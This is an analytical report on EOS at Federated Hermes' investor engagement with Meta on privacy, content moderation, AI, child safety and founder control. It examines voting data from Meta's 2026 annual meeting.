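# EOS at Federated Hermes and Meta: engagement on AI, content moderation and governance

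## EOS, Meta and how investor engagement works

EOS at Federated Hermes is a stewardship provider. It asks companies to make changes on behalf of investors, which is called engagement, and helps those investors vote their shares, but it doesn't manage their money. Its clients are mostly pension funds. Since 2018, EOS has pressed one of the companies they own shares in, Meta Platforms, on privacy, harmful content, human rights, child safety and artificial intelligence (AI). Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is a difficult target for engagement because its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, can outvote all the other shareholders combined.

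The legal entity behind the EOS name is Hermes Equity Ownership Services Limited, in London. Federated Hermes Limited owns all of it, and the American fund manager Federated Hermes, Inc. owns Federated Hermes Limited. EOS at Federated Hermes's *Policy & Context Disclosure* (2026) traces the business to 1983, when its predecessor began managing the pension funds of BT and the Post Office. A corporate governance team followed in 1996. EOS began in 2004, after pension funds asked for help acting as owners of the companies they held. Pension plans still make up 61% of the client base. By location, 43% of the client base is in continental Europe, 27% in the United Kingdom and 8% in the United States.

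EOS advised on about $2.4 trillion of assets at the end of 2025, according to EOS at Federated Hermes' *Activities & Outcomes Report 2025* (2026). The assets belong to its clients, and EOS cannot use them to buy or sell Meta shares. They also include corporate bonds and money market holdings, which carry no vote at an annual meeting. The total helps explain why a company might take a call from EOS, but it does not show how many Meta votes support any particular request.

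### How EOS works on a company

EOS starts by adding up its clients' holdings and choosing about 300 companies for sustained engagement, based on the size of the holding, the financial importance of the problem and the feasibility of progress. It also engages with other companies because of a vote, a client's request or a controversy, and in 2025 there were 559 of these.

For the companies on the list, EOS's staff (it calls them engagers) set objectives, each of them a specific change they want to see. The objectives follow a three-year plan that EOS revises every year after surveying its clients. Since 2009 EOS has tracked each objective through four milestones:

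1. EOS raises the concern with the company at the appropriate level.
2. The company acknowledges it as a serious investor concern that deserves a response.
3. The company develops a credible strategy, or sets stretching targets.
4. The company carries out the strategy or other measures.

Investor engagement can take years. EOS at Federated Hermes, in its *Public Engagement Report Q2 2026* (2026), describes how it asked the Canadian Imperial Bank of Commerce to publish principles for trustworthy AI. EOS first discussed AI with the bank's senior leaders in 2020. The bank presented an early version of its principles at an investor day in 2021, and EOS wrote afterwards to ask whether it would finalise and publish them. In 2023 EOS raised the possibility of bias in algorithms and datasets. The bank published its commitment in 2024. The process took four years even though the bank was, by EOS's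 account, cooperative throughout. The account does not show whether the bank would have published the principles without being asked.

The first milestone requires nothing of the company, so an objective that has "advanced" may be one where EOS has only delivered its message to the right person. In 2025 EOS at Federated Hermes worked on 1,361 objectives across all companies and completed 169. In the edition of its *2025 Annual Review* (2026) for the British Coal Staff Superannuation Scheme, a UK pension fund, EOS counts 114 completed objectives but marks 30 of them as only partially completed. The engager picks the label from a menu, and EOS concedes in a footnote that this is in most cases "necessarily a subjective assessment".

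EOS spends most of its effort between milestones on private conversation with companies, by meeting, call, letter or email. It prefers to deal with the board's chair, the lead independent director (an outside director who speaks for the others), or the heads of board committees. In 2025 it reached the chief executive or chair at 73 of its core companies. Elsewhere it dealt with company secretaries, subject specialists or investor relations staff.

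If the conversation stalls, EOS can escalate by joining other investors, speaking at the annual meeting, opposing management in a vote, or filing its own resolution. It normally warns a company before speaking at its meeting. Barnes and El Moufti (2026), both of EOS, describe how EOS pointed out at BMW's 2026 annual meeting that the management board consisted of one woman and six men, and asked how the company meant to show leadership on diversity. The chair replied that appointments are based on qualifications but that the pipeline of women should strengthen. EOS also occasionally publicises its voting recommendations to draw attention to concerns it regards as material, according to its entry in the directory of IPE, a publication for pension investors.

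EOS also advocates for regulation, which would bind Meta regardless of its shareholders' views. When the UK government consulted on children's online safety in 2026, EOS supported a legal minimum age for social media, preferably 15 or 16, and age limits on design features that drive compulsive use.

Most of EOS's votes against management must come from the routine application of written guidelines, although EOS presents such a vote as a step for cases where dialogue has "consistently stalled". By its own figures, EOS provided its voting service at 13,516 shareholder meetings in 2025, and at 63% of them at least one vote went against management. Dialogue cannot have broken down at some 8,500 companies, most of which EOS had not spoken to that year. A vote against a Meta director is therefore weak evidence of escalation by itself, and the stated reason for it matters more.

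### Why outsiders see so little

EOS deliberately keeps most engagement private. It argues that boards speak more frankly in private, that headlines can damage trust, and that privacy keeps the media from misrepresenting its clients' positions. This is a reasonable case, and many investors would make it, but privacy also makes the results harder for outsiders to check. Clients can follow each objective on a confidential portal, while everyone else gets selected case studies, typically about objectives that have moved forward.

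EOS sends its draft case studies to the companies for a fact-check. This gives some assurance that a meeting took place and that a policy changed, but it doesn't show that EOS caused the change. EOS gives less detail about stalled work, and says it anonymises these examples to protect its relationships with companies. The anonymity is weak in the 2025 example, about executive pay, because the footnotes cite Amazon's proxy statement. If Meta has flatly refused something in private, the public may never learn of it, so the published record probably leans towards success.

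### Who decides a vote

Shareholders rarely attend annual meetings in person. They vote by proxy, sending instructions in advance. A large pension fund may have thousands of meetings to cover each year, which is why there is a market for voting advice.

The *Compliance Statement* (2025) of EOS at Federated Hermes describes how EOS produced voting recommendations as of June 2025. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), a research firm, applies EOS's guidelines to each item on a meeting's agenda. Clients can pay extra for their own guidelines. For most companies, the result goes to the client as a recommendation without further work by EOS, unless ISS flags an item for a decision. For companies on a watchlist, which includes the 300 or so in the core programme, an engager reviews every item and may depart from the guidelines, for instance to support a director because talks are going well.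 Difficult votes go to a senior colleague or a director of EOS. Clients can instruct a different vote from the one recommended, and EOS says they "retain full discretion over their final voting decision at all times".

EOS at Federated Hermes (2025) uses the same language in its North American guidelines of that year, promising to "recommend votes in favour of proposals unless there is a good reason" to do otherwise.

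EOS changed how it describes its voting service in 2026. According to EOS at Federated Hermes' *Public Engagement Report Q1 2026* (2026), each client "adopts a voting policy that represents their own beliefs" and acts independently, while EOS implements the policy. Clients can still vote as they wish. The wording also changed between two consecutive quarterly reports to HESTA, an Australian pension fund. In EOS at Federated Hermes' *Q4 2025 Voting Report*, EOS "made voting recommendations at 557 meetings", while in EOS at Federated Hermes' *Q1 2026 Voting Report* (2026), it "implemented your vote policy at 520 meetings".

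EOS also applied the new wording retroactively. Its *Q4 2025 Voting Report* to the British Coal scheme still refers to recommendations, but in the scheme's annual review EOS describes the whole of 2025 as a year in which it implemented the scheme's policy. EOS was still issuing recommendations when Meta held its 2025 annual meeting, but in April 2026 it described its support for a child safety proposal there as the result of applying clients' voting policies.

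EOS does not appear to have explained the change publicly or said when it took effect. How much changed in substance is also unclear, since its contracts with clients are private. The documented process looks much the same. EOS at Federated Hermes wrote in April 2026 that clients who use its voting service adopt EOS's own global guidelines as their policy. EOS still drafts those guidelines, ISS still supplies the research, and EOS's engagers still judge the hard cases. The attribution has clearly changed, as EOS's publications now present votes it once described as its advice as applications of the client's policy.

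Saying that "EOS voted" at Meta is imprecise in any year, because EOS's clients hold the shares and can vote differently from one another. EOS's voting totals for 2026 combine "all client policies", which could hide a split on a given item. Many clients publish their votes on their own websites, and those records are better evidence of what a particular fund did. Under Federated Hermes' *Global Voting Policy & Guidelines* (2026), the fund-management business sets its own voting policy and hires EOS to carry it out, so a vote by one of Federated Hermes' own funds does not establish how EOS's outside clients voted.

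### Meta's annual meeting and its two boards

Meta's shareholders vote once a year, usually in late May. They elect the directors, ratify the choice of auditor, and vote on shareholder proposals and, in some years, executive pay. A shareholder proposal is a request that an investor puts on the ballot, often for a report on some risk. In the US these proposals are usually not binding, so a board may lawfully ignore one that wins a majority, but the vote still measures shareholder discontent.

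Fewer such proposals now reach a vote. Because of regulatory changes in the US, investors withdrew or negotiated some proposals in 2026 and companies excluded others, according to Barnes and El Moufti. EOS implemented votes on 404 US shareholder resolutions in the first half of that year, and its clients' policies supported 226 of them, or 56%. EOS often objects that a proposal is too prescriptive.

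At most companies, shareholders can stop a board's plan if enough of them vote against it. In April 2026, more than half of the votes at the oil company BP went against its plan to drop its existing climate reporting. Shareholders cannot do this at Meta without Zuckerberg's consent, because Meta has dual-class shares. The Class A shares that the public buys carry one vote each, while Class B shares carry ten. Zuckerberg holds nearly all the Class B shares, so he can elect every director and defeat any proposal.

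Investors commonly respond to such a structure by asking for a sunset provision, a rule that ends the extra votes after a set time or event. They also estimate the outside vote, meaning the result without Zuckerberg's shares. The official count does not list his votes separately, so investors assume he voted as the board advised, which is reasonable for most items.

Investors use "the board" at Meta to mean the board of directors, which Zuckerberg chairs. Shareholders elect it, and it is legally responsible for overseeing the company, including its strategy, risks and chief executive. EOS holds the responsible director to account for a failing, usually the chair of the board committee in charge of the matter.

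The Oversight Board is separate from Meta's board of directors. Facebook created it to rule on content moderation, meaning what the platforms remove, limit or label. Its members come from outside the company, and a trust funded by Meta pays for the work. Users can appeal to it over individual posts, and Meta can refer cases. Meta has committed to following its rulings on those posts unless doing so would break the law, but the wider policy recommendations that come with them are not binding. Shareholders do not elect its members, who have no say over Meta's spending, executives or share structure, so its rulings do not make the directors answerable to investors.

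### The engagement in dates

Some of these entries are Meta's own landmarks, which help to place EOS's requests in time.

- **2018:** EOS begins to press Facebook, in the year of the Cambridge Analytica data scandal.
- **July 2020:** Facebook publishes the final report of its civil rights audit, an outside review of how its policies and products affect discrimination and protected groups.
- **October 2020:** The Oversight Board starts accepting cases.
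- **October 2021:** Facebook, Inc. becomes Meta Platforms.
- **July 2022:** Meta publishes its first human rights report.
- **April 2025:** EOS issues its Digital Governance Principles, which it goes on to use in judging AI proposals.
- **May 2025:** EOS backs a shareholder proposal for a report on child safety at Meta.
- **First half of 2026:** EOS applies its clients' human rights voting policy at Meta, and their policies support proposals on AI training data and on the energy demand of data centres.

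## What EOS asked of Meta on content, algorithms and AI

EOS's central complaint about Meta is about how it makes money. Meta sells advertising, so it earns more when people click, like, post and share more, and EOS believes this helps harmful content spread. In Federated Hermes' *The digital dilemma* (2022), EOS wrote that its engagement had focused on a business model "designed to drive hits and impressions". It expects the harm to hurt shareholders too, through fines, lawsuits and a weaker brand. When the paper was published, WhatsApp had already been fined €225 million under EU privacy law, and the attorney general of Texas was suing Meta over its use of biometric data.

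EOS offers little evidence of its own that the business model causes the harm. *EOS Digital Rights Principles* (2022) supports the claim with a footnote to a report by Ranking Digital Rights, a research group that scores technology companies on privacy and free expression. EOS has also worded the link differently over time. In 2022 it wrote that such business models may cause problematic content to spread, in 2023 that Meta's contributes to the spread, and in 2025 that such models may exacerbate it.

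The financial argument also has a difficulty. In 2021 Apple began letting iPhone users stop apps from tracking them, and Meta's shares fell sharply in February 2022 after it said the change was hurting its earnings. EOS cites this as a warning to companies that depend on personal data, but it also shows how much Meta could lose by giving users the kind of choice EOS wants. EOS's case therefore depends on fines and lost trust outweighing the extra advertising revenue in the long run. That is plausible, but EOS doesn't estimate either amount for Meta. EOS's *Digital Governance Principles* of April 2025 cites research by the consultancy Bain & Company, which found that companies with a comprehensive approach to responsible AI earn twice the return on their AI investment. This finding has little bearing on social media, and it may only reflect that well-run companies are good at both responsible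 AI and earning a return.

### How the standards grew

EOS began engaging companies on data privacy and AI in April 2018 and published its first standards a year later. Chow, Frame and colleagues (2019), in *Investors' Expectations on Responsible Artificial Intelligence and Data Governance*, set out six principles: trust, transparency, action, integrity, accountability and safety. Much of the paper is about bias, which they trace through a system's data, processing and results. Their example is a lender that feeds US zip codes into a credit model. Because many neighbourhoods are segregated, the zip code can stand in for ethnicity, and the model's recommendations may lead to unfair lending. They expected companies to know the likely biases and be able to test for them, but not to prove their models unbiased.

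Chow and colleagues also worried about feedback loops, in which an algorithm's output becomes its next input and any bias grows. This is close to the later concern about algorithmic amplification, the spread of content through automated ranking and recommendation. On content moderation, they mostly wanted investors to ask whether the human reviewers had received training on bias, whether the reviewers could stay consistent when the rules changed daily, and what the benchmark was for calling a comment offensive.

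EOS then moved from AI ethics towards human rights. In 2021 it signed an investor statement on digital rights that relied on the Ranking Digital Rights index, and it gave feedback on how the index should score protections for children. It also signed the Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Investor statement on European digital rights regulation* (2022). That statement calls advertising built on tracking "a global system of commercial surveillance", which is much harsher language than anything in EOS's own papers.

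EOS's 2022 principles apply the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights to digital products. Under the UN principles, a company should have a human rights policy, carry out human rights due diligence (finding, preventing and accounting for harm to people's rights) and give people a way to seek remedy. In 2025 EOS updated its standards for generative AI. The requests most relevant to Meta changed as follows.

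| Subject | 2019 paper | 2022 principles | 2025 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm disclosure | Explain inputs, process and outputs in understandable steps | Disclose what algorithms are for, how they work, what they optimise for and which variables they use | Same, with independent audits of AI systems as a suggested measure |
| User choice | Offer free choice over data; consider an opt-out from targeted advertising | Let users decide whether algorithms shape their experience; obtain consent to collect, infer, share and keep data | Same, with consent explicitly covering targeted advertising |
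| Bias | Make all reasonable efforts to avoid it | Act to eliminate unintended racial, gender and other biases | Same; consider synthetic data where real data are unrepresentative |
| Disinformation | Not among the six principles | Explain how the company handles false or misleading content; label bot accounts and their posts | Same, and require labels on deepfakes |
| Moderation reports | Questions about reviewers' training and consistency | Publish the rules, detection methods, and the volume and nature of action taken; offer clear appeals | Same, for any business that relies on user content |
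| Children | Avoid designs that encourage addiction, for all users | Limit data collection and profiling; set minimum ages; report enforcement and the share of revenue from under-age users | Same, and make AI that children might use safe by design, with testing after release |

Most of these requests are about disclosure. EOS wants Meta to publish its rules, explain its algorithms and report how much content it removes, but it says much less about what the rules should be. For instance, it doesn't ask platforms to employ fact-checkers, though in 2025 it passed on advice from three computer scientists that companies should teach users to spot and report disinformation, as well as invest in their own detection. A company can meet much of this list while removing less content. EOS seems aware of the general problem. In its review of 2024 for Hostplus, an Australian pension fund, EOS head Leon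 Kamhi wrote that stewardship and regulation had arguably "over-focused on disclosure" at the expense of real-world outcomes.

Meta already did some of what EOS wanted. The 2022 principles use Meta's community standards and enforcement reports as their example of good practice in content moderation. In the 2025 edition, the content moderation examples come from Tencent, Apple and Alphabet, and EOS gives no reason for the change.

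### From Cambridge Analytica to the first human rights report

EOS's dialogue with Facebook began in 2018, after news that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had harvested data from millions of Facebook profiles without consent. *Meta Platforms* (2023) is EOS's fullest public account of the dialogue. On a call, Facebook described privacy and content management as a continuing challenge that it took seriously. EOS asked it to set out more clearly what it would do and to include progress on privacy in its quarterly reporting.

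Facebook committed to investigating apps that had held large amounts of user data before its 2014 policy change. It also promised tighter limits on developers and clearer information for users about which apps could access their data. EOS lists these commitments under "changes at the company", but Facebook was also under pressure from regulators, legislators and the press, and would very probably have made them without EOS. The case study does not show that Facebook added the quarterly privacy reporting.

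EOS was more specific in its next recorded intervention on rights, on a joint investor call that the Council on Ethics of the Swedish National Pension Funds organised about Facebook's draft human rights policy. EOS suggested that the company explain how it chooses what to examine in its human rights due diligence, and be more explicit about how it identifies "salient" issues, meaning those where the harm to people could be most severe.

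Meta later did something close to what EOS had suggested. In 2022 it carried out a company-wide assessment and disclosed eight salient risks, including threats to free expression, privacy, equality and the best interests of children. The UN principles call for this kind of work anyway, so this is weak evidence that EOS influenced Meta. Meta's *Human rights report* on 2025 is still based on the 2022 list, although Meta drew up that list before it launched its AI assistant.

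By early 2022 EOS had set a formal objective for Meta to assess the human rights impact of its most salient issues, including new products such as the virtual worlds of the metaverse. EOS also pressed Meta to explain how it was applying the UN principles in Myanmar to reduce harm and protect human rights defenders.

Meta published its first human rights report that July. Responsible Investor's *'Room for improvement'* listed EOS, AXA IM and NEI Investments among the investors who found it inadequate. EOS did find useful information on how Meta enforces its community standards, and it noted new rules against mass harassment and veiled threats. But it remained concerned about the business model, and in October 2023 it still hoped a future report would include an assessment of the metaverse. Meta's report on 2025 covers its headset and glasses division, including a long passage on how a new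 wristband helps people with disabilities, but contains no such assessment.

### Consent and ranking

User consent is the clearest example of a request that, by EOS's own account, Meta had not met. EOS bases the request on EU privacy law, which requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and doubts that ticking a box under long terms and conditions qualifies. In 2023, EOS judged that Meta's report fell short of the highest standard, a commitment to obtain consent for collecting, inferring, sharing and keeping user data. EOS also made the much smaller request that Meta use videos and images to explain its privacy policies, as it had already praised Alphabet for doing.

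Meta's latest report describes Private Processing, which handles requests to its AI on WhatsApp in a secure cloud that even Meta cannot look into, and a lawsuit against the maker of an app for creating fake nude images. These measures protect people from prying or abuse but don't give them more say over the data Meta gathers for advertising. EOS has not published a newer verdict on consent, so the failure is documented only up to October 2023.

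On ranking, Meta has moved towards EOS in some ways. It began publishing plain-language descriptions of its ranking systems in 2023, and EU law now obliges it to offer European users recommendations that are not based on profiling. On political content, it has moved away from EOS. In January 2025 it ended limits dating from 2021 on how much civic content people see, and began recommending more political posts based on signals such as what a user has liked. Meta presents this as giving people a voice, but it also spreads content based on likes, which EOS has complained about since 2022.

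### The civil rights audit

Facebook's own auditors had raised similar concerns before EOS wrote its digital rights principles. In the final report of the civil rights audit in July 2020, civil rights advocate Laura Murphy and her team acknowledged that Facebook had begun testing its AI models for bias, but they wanted it to act more urgently and make such checks mandatory across the company. They also urged Facebook to stop its algorithms from driving people into echo chambers of extremism.

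EOS does not mention the audit in the accounts of its Meta dialogue that it published in 2022, 2023 and 2026.

EOS has described following up a civil rights audit at Apple, but not at Meta. EOS at Federated Hermes' *Case study* (2025) says EOS asked Apple for an outside audit in early 2022 and recommended support for a shareholder proposal on the subject, which passed with 54% of the vote. EOS also pressed Apple to address the civil rights effects of its machine learning algorithms. Apple completed the audit in 2023, with 40 recommendations, and EOS was still asking in 2025 how it would carry them out. Facebook had finished its own audit before EOS made the request to Apple, so EOS had no need to ask for one, but it could have followed up the recommendations.

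### The January 2025 changes

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its US fact-checking partnerships after eight years. Poynter (2025), whose fact-checking site PolitiFact was one of the partners, reported that Mark Zuckerberg attributed the decision to the political environment after Donald Trump's election victory, a wish to return to free expression, and the mistakes that complex moderation systems make.

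Besides changing its fact-checking, Meta rewrote its hateful conduct policy to allow more discussion of immigration and gender. It focused its automated detection on illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud, and now generally waits for a user's report before acting on less severe ones. It also requires a much higher level of confidence before its systems remove a post.

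Meta replaced its US fact-checkers with Community Notes, which adult users write and rate. A note appears on a post only if enough contributors who have usually disagreed with each other find it helpful. Meta kept professional fact-checkers outside the US and asked the Oversight Board which countries to leave out of any expansion of Community Notes. The board published its advice in March 2026.

Meta defends these changes on human rights grounds. Its human rights report on 2025 lists them as measures against one of its eight salient risks, that its own moderation restricts free expression. EOS accepts that this risk exists, since it asks companies to balance free expression against their duty to remove problematic content. Meta also says it assessed the risks to equality beforehand and took account of safeguards such as user reports, but the report gives no findings from that assessment.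 Investors therefore have to rely on Meta's judgment of whether the safeguards are adequate, which EOS's request for impact assessments was meant to change.

Outside reactions differed. EFF (2025), the American digital rights group, welcomed Meta's admission that automated moderation makes many errors, including removing LGBTQ+ content, and hoped Meta would apply the looser rules evenly. It also defended fact-checking as a way to answer false claims without censorship. *The Art of the (Platform) Deal*, a scholarly article, is more hostile and interprets the end of fact-checking as an attempt to win favour with right-wing politicians. The European Audiovisual Observatory noted that the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from their algorithms, and that Meta could face sanctions if it fails to do so. Fines can reach 6%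 of global revenue, which is the kind of regulatory cost EOS has in mind.

EOS does not appear to have commented publicly on Meta's changes. Shortly before Meta announced them, EOS had called proper controls on misinformation increasingly "critical" in the 2025 plan in its review for Hostplus. Its Digital Governance Principles, published three months after the announcement, warn that revenue-maximising companies with inadequate moderation risk fines and damage to their brand. They cite the August 2024 riots in the UK as an example of what disinformation can do, but don't mention Meta's changes. EOS may have raised the matter privately, but a client reading only its public papers would not learn that one of its main targets had just cut back its moderation.

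### Child safety and AI

EOS's recorded dialogue with Meta in 2025 was about AI and children's safety. In *Mitigating AI risks to children*, an article in EOS's report for the first quarter of 2026, Teverson and Pandit describe what they call a constructive meeting with Meta's corporate legal team. They discussed Meta's recent steps to require a parent's permission before children change certain settings, and EOS encouraged more transparency. The article mentions no commitment by Meta and no date for a follow-up.

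EOS may have learned more from some other companies, and it published more about them. Apple's online safety lawyer discussed on-device nudity detection and parental approval built into apps such as FaceTime. Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, described a separate mode for minors, limits on hours of use and refunds when children send money to creators. LY Corp of Japan brought staff from its AI ethics and children's services teams. Teverson and Pandit conclude that Western companies such as Apple rely on filtering and privacy, while Asian companies more often use strict age checks to separate children from adults. The two plan to consider whether good practice in one market should raise what EOS expects in another.

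In 2025, Meta added protections beyond the Teen Accounts that Instagram had introduced the year before. By default, teenagers should now see roughly what they would see in a film suitable for ages 13 and over, and parents can choose a stricter setting. Meta also announced controls over how teenagers use its AI characters and assistant, summaries for parents of the topics their children discuss with AI, and safer responses to prompts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. To explain these measures, Meta cites the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, including the idea that children need more freedom as they mature.

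These steps fit EOS's request for child-safe AI, but several were announcements, and a parent or investor would still need evidence that they work. Meta's main framework for advanced AI sets thresholds for catastrophic misuse in cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but has nothing comparable on children or bias, so it doesn't provide that evidence. EOS has also asked companies since 2022 to report what share of their revenue comes from under-age users. Meta gives no such figure in its human rights report, and Teverson and Pandit do not say whether EOS asked for it at the meeting.

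## Founder control, the board and votes on directors

EOS cannot force any of these changes on Meta, because Mark Zuckerberg controls 60.8% of the votes with about 13.5% of the shares (Meta, *Definitive Proxy Statement*, 2026). After its first talks with Facebook about privacy in 2018, EOS took up the dual-class shares, executive pay and the make-up of the board.

### The case for equal votes

EOS supports "one share, one vote", so that voting power matches financial stake, and discourages any departure from it (EOS at Federated Hermes, *North America Vote Guidelines*, 2025). Where a company already has several share classes, EOS encourages a sunset provision but doesn't set a time limit for it. It also expects the independent directors to meet or write to the holder of the extra votes every year to ask for such a provision. NorthStar Asset Management (2026), whose pension plan put the issue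 on Meta's ballot that year, suggested phasing out the extra votes within seven years or another period that the board could justify.

EOS also wants an independent chair. It thinks the chief executive should manage the business and the chair should manage the board, and that one person doing both has too much power and too little oversight. As a stopgap, it accepts a lead independent director with formal powers. Zuckerberg holds both roles at Meta, and the share structure lets him decide who sits on the board, so each arrangement makes the other worse.

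Meta defends the share structure mainly by saying it lets the board and management focus on the long term. It cites "various studies" showing that such structures do not hinder performance, but does not name them. It also says that the independent directors protect other shareholders and that Zuckerberg's knowledge of the company makes him valuable as chair. Nasdaq's rules allow a company with a controlling shareholder to go without a majority of independent directors, but Meta has such a majority and counts every director except Zuckerberg as independent.

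Meta's results give this defence some support. Revenue rose 22% in 2025, to $201 billion, with an operating margin of 41%. But Meta might have done as well under ordinary voting rules, and success so far doesn't explain why the control should have no end date. NorthStar lists fines, a $190 million settlement over privacy and a fall in the share price over AI spending, but it doesn't show that equal votes would have prevented them either. Boards can also fail without a controlling founder. Glassman and Gornsztejn, in *Assessing board culture and dynamics*, an article for EOS, use Wells Fargo as an example of a board that may have deferred too much to a strong chair and chief executive. Equal votes would let shareholders remove such a board, which is a real benefit but a smaller one than NorthStar suggests.

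Ending the extra votes at Meta would also change how its directors are elected. If Class B shares fall below half of the total voting power, Meta's charter automatically splits the board into three groups, and shareholders elect only one group each year. Meta acknowledges that this could delay or prevent a change of control. When such a board has no sunset provision, EOS generally opposes the directors responsible. A plan for equal votes would therefore have to change this rule too, or shareholders would immediately lose some of the power they gained over the board.

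Meta could also point out that EOS's ultimate parent, Federated Hermes, Inc., has voting and non-voting shares. Holders of the non-voting shares have less say than Meta's Class A shareholders, who get one vote per share. EOS says its views are its own. The parent's share structure has no bearing on whether EOS is right about Meta, but companies can easily cite it in reply.

### The vote of May 2026

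NorthStar's proposal asked for a plan to give every share one vote. Meta's official filing of the results, *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), gives the vote totals. In *Meta AGM Results* (2026), the governance newsletter Mr. CorpGov estimated how outside shareholders voted by subtracting Zuckerberg's votes from the votes against the proposal. Figures from Meta's two filings give the same result.

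| Item | Number |
|---|---|
| Votes for | 1,312,681,056 |
| Votes against | 3,647,675,248 |
| Support, all votes | 26.5% |
| Zuckerberg's votes (341,823,978 Class B shares × 10, plus 639,347 Class A shares) | 3,418,879,127 |
| Votes against, without Zuckerberg's | 228,796,121 |
| Support, outside vote | 85.2% |

The proposal could not have passed without Zuckerberg's support. All other shares, including those that weren't voted, carried about 2.2 billion votes. If all of them had backed the proposal, it would have won 39% and lost by about 1.2 billion votes.

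The 85.2% estimate assumes that Zuckerberg voted all his shares against the proposal, which is a very safe assumption given the filing. All but about 70,000 of the 342 million Class B shares were represented at the meeting, so almost all of his were. The 3.6 billion votes against also far exceeded the total held by all other shareholders, so most must have been his, and he had no obvious reason to split his vote.

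The estimate also leaves out abstentions and about 213 million broker non-votes, which are shares whose owners gave their brokers no instructions. This omission matters more, because those owners may have been content with the current structure. But even if every outside vote not cast in favour counts as opposition, the proposal still had the support of about 60% of the votes that Zuckerberg doesn't control.

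Outside shareholders have held this view for years. NorthStar put outside support at 88% in 2025, and PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a page where investors declare how they plan to vote, gives NorthStar's figure for 2024 as 84%. Small differences in method could explain the change. EOS's guidelines support what the proposal asks for, but Barnes and El Moufti do not say how EOS's clients voted on it in 2026.

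The Treasurer of Illinois and a Schroders fund asked Meta to publish voting results by share class, which would replace these estimates with official figures. The proposal won 20.1% of all votes and 64.7% of the outside vote. Meta replied that few companies publish such figures and that investors can already make informed assessments from its disclosures. Meta is largely right about proposals that Zuckerberg clearly opposes, as the calculation above shows, but official figures would help more where his vote is less obvious.

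Meta's structure also makes one of EOS's rules less effective. EOS generally opposes responsible directors when a company ignores a shareholder proposal that won a majority. No proposal can win a majority at Meta against Zuckerberg's wishes, and EOS doesn't say in its guidelines whether a majority of outside shareholders' votes would count.

### Holding directors to account

Under a more direct rule for companies like Meta, EOS generally recommends voting against the responsible directors where a company with several share classes has no sunset provision, no commitment to one, or no disclosed evidence of good engagement with the holder of the extra votes. Meta has no sunset provision and rejects the change. In its reply to NorthStar, the board says a committee regularly reviews the share structure, but does not mention asking Zuckerberg to give up his extra votes.

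At Meta, the responsible director would be Zuckerberg, as chair of the board, or Peggy Alford, who chairs the compensation, nominating and governance committee. Alford was previously chief financial officer of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organisation that Zuckerberg founded with his wife.

Shareholders who oppose either of them can only register disapproval. Meta elects directors by plurality, so the nominees with the most votes in favour win and withheld votes have no effect. With twelve nominees for twelve seats, a single vote in favour would be enough to elect each one. EOS also objects to plurality voting, and may oppose directors at companies that don't require a majority. A majority rule would change little at Meta, however, since Zuckerberg could supply the majority.

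The outside vote still shows where investors are unhappy. These are the results from May 2026, with the estimates from *Meta AGM Results*.

| Director | Role on the board | All votes | Outside vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Elkann | Compensation, nominating and governance | 82.7% | 44.6% |
| Peggy Alford | Chair, compensation, nominating and governance; audit and privacy | 86.4% | 56.3% |
| Andrew Houston | Compensation, nominating and governance | 91.1% | 71.4% |
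| Tony Xu | Compensation, nominating and governance | 91.2% | 71.7% |
| Dana White | Risk and strategy | 91.4% | 72.5% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Chair of the board | 93.6% | 79.4% |
| Marc Andreessen | Risk and strategy | 95.9% | 87.0% |
| Robert Kimmitt | Lead independent director | 97.1% | 90.8% |
| Nancy Killefer | Chair, audit and privacy | 97.3% | 91.3% |
| John Arnold | Risk and strategy; audit and privacy | 99.0% | 96.8% |
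| Patrick Collison | No committee | 99.0% | 96.8% |
| Charles Songhurst | Chair, risk and strategy | 99.1% | 97.0% |

The four members of the compensation, nominating and governance committee received the least support from outside shareholders. This is consistent with investors blaming the committee for the share structure, executive pay or both, but the vote totals cannot show which.

Elkann, who lost the outside vote, is probably a special case. He attended at least 70% of his meetings in 2025, short of the usual 75%, which Meta attributed to unavoidable conflicts. White had a similar attendance record but did much better in the outside vote. Elkann also runs the investment company Exor and is executive chairman of Stellantis and Ferrari. Under EOS's guideline, a director should hold no more than the equivalent of four public directorships. By EOS's method of counting, Elkann's roles,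 including his seat at Meta, add up to twelve. EOS therefore had grounds to oppose him, but this doesn't establish that it did.

EOS at Federated Hermes has said very little about its position on individual Meta directors. In its 2023 case study, EOS named no directors but wrote that it had used its recommendations to acknowledge "some positive consideration of shareholder feedback" and to signal support for further change.

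Barnes and El Moufti report that EOS applied its clients' human rights voting policy at 15 companies in the first half of 2026, including Meta, Amazon and Starbucks. The policy calls for votes against directors when there is enough evidence that a company caused or contributed to egregious human rights harm and failed to provide an appropriate remedy. Barnes and El Moufti don't identify the harm at Meta or the director EOS held responsible. Killefer would be a natural choice because Meta assigns content governance to her committee, and Zuckerberg would be another. If EOS's clients did vote against Killefer, few other investors did.

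### Has the board become more independent?

EOS attended Facebook's annual meeting in 2020 and asked how the board could reassure investors that directors were challenging the chief executive and management enough. The company did not answer. EOS doesn't say whether it asked again at a later meeting.

EOS had also asked the company to renew its board faster, including by adding an independent director with international expertise, and set an objective of two new independent directors. By EOS's count, the company appointed three in 2020 and a fourth in 2022. Kimmitt, a former US ambassador to Germany, joined in 2020. That met the objective, but in 2023 EOS still questioned the board's effectiveness because the dual-class shares remained.

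Five more of the current directors joined in 2024 or 2025. Average tenure is now about six and a half years, well within the ten that EOS encourages. The mix of backgrounds is less reassuring, because half of the directors, counting Zuckerberg, are chief executives. Glassman and Gornsztejn warn of blind spots on long-serving boards made up largely of chief executives and financial experts, though Meta's board is newer than that. Houston and Xu, who sit on the governance committee, each chair the company they run. They may sincerely believe in combining the roles, but they are unlikely to press Zuckerberg to separate them.

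Kimmitt has many of the powers that EOS wants a lead independent director to have. He can call meetings of the full board or of the independent directors alone, put items on the agenda and lead the evaluation of the chief executive. EOS would also have him approve the agenda, but at Meta he sets it with Zuckerberg.

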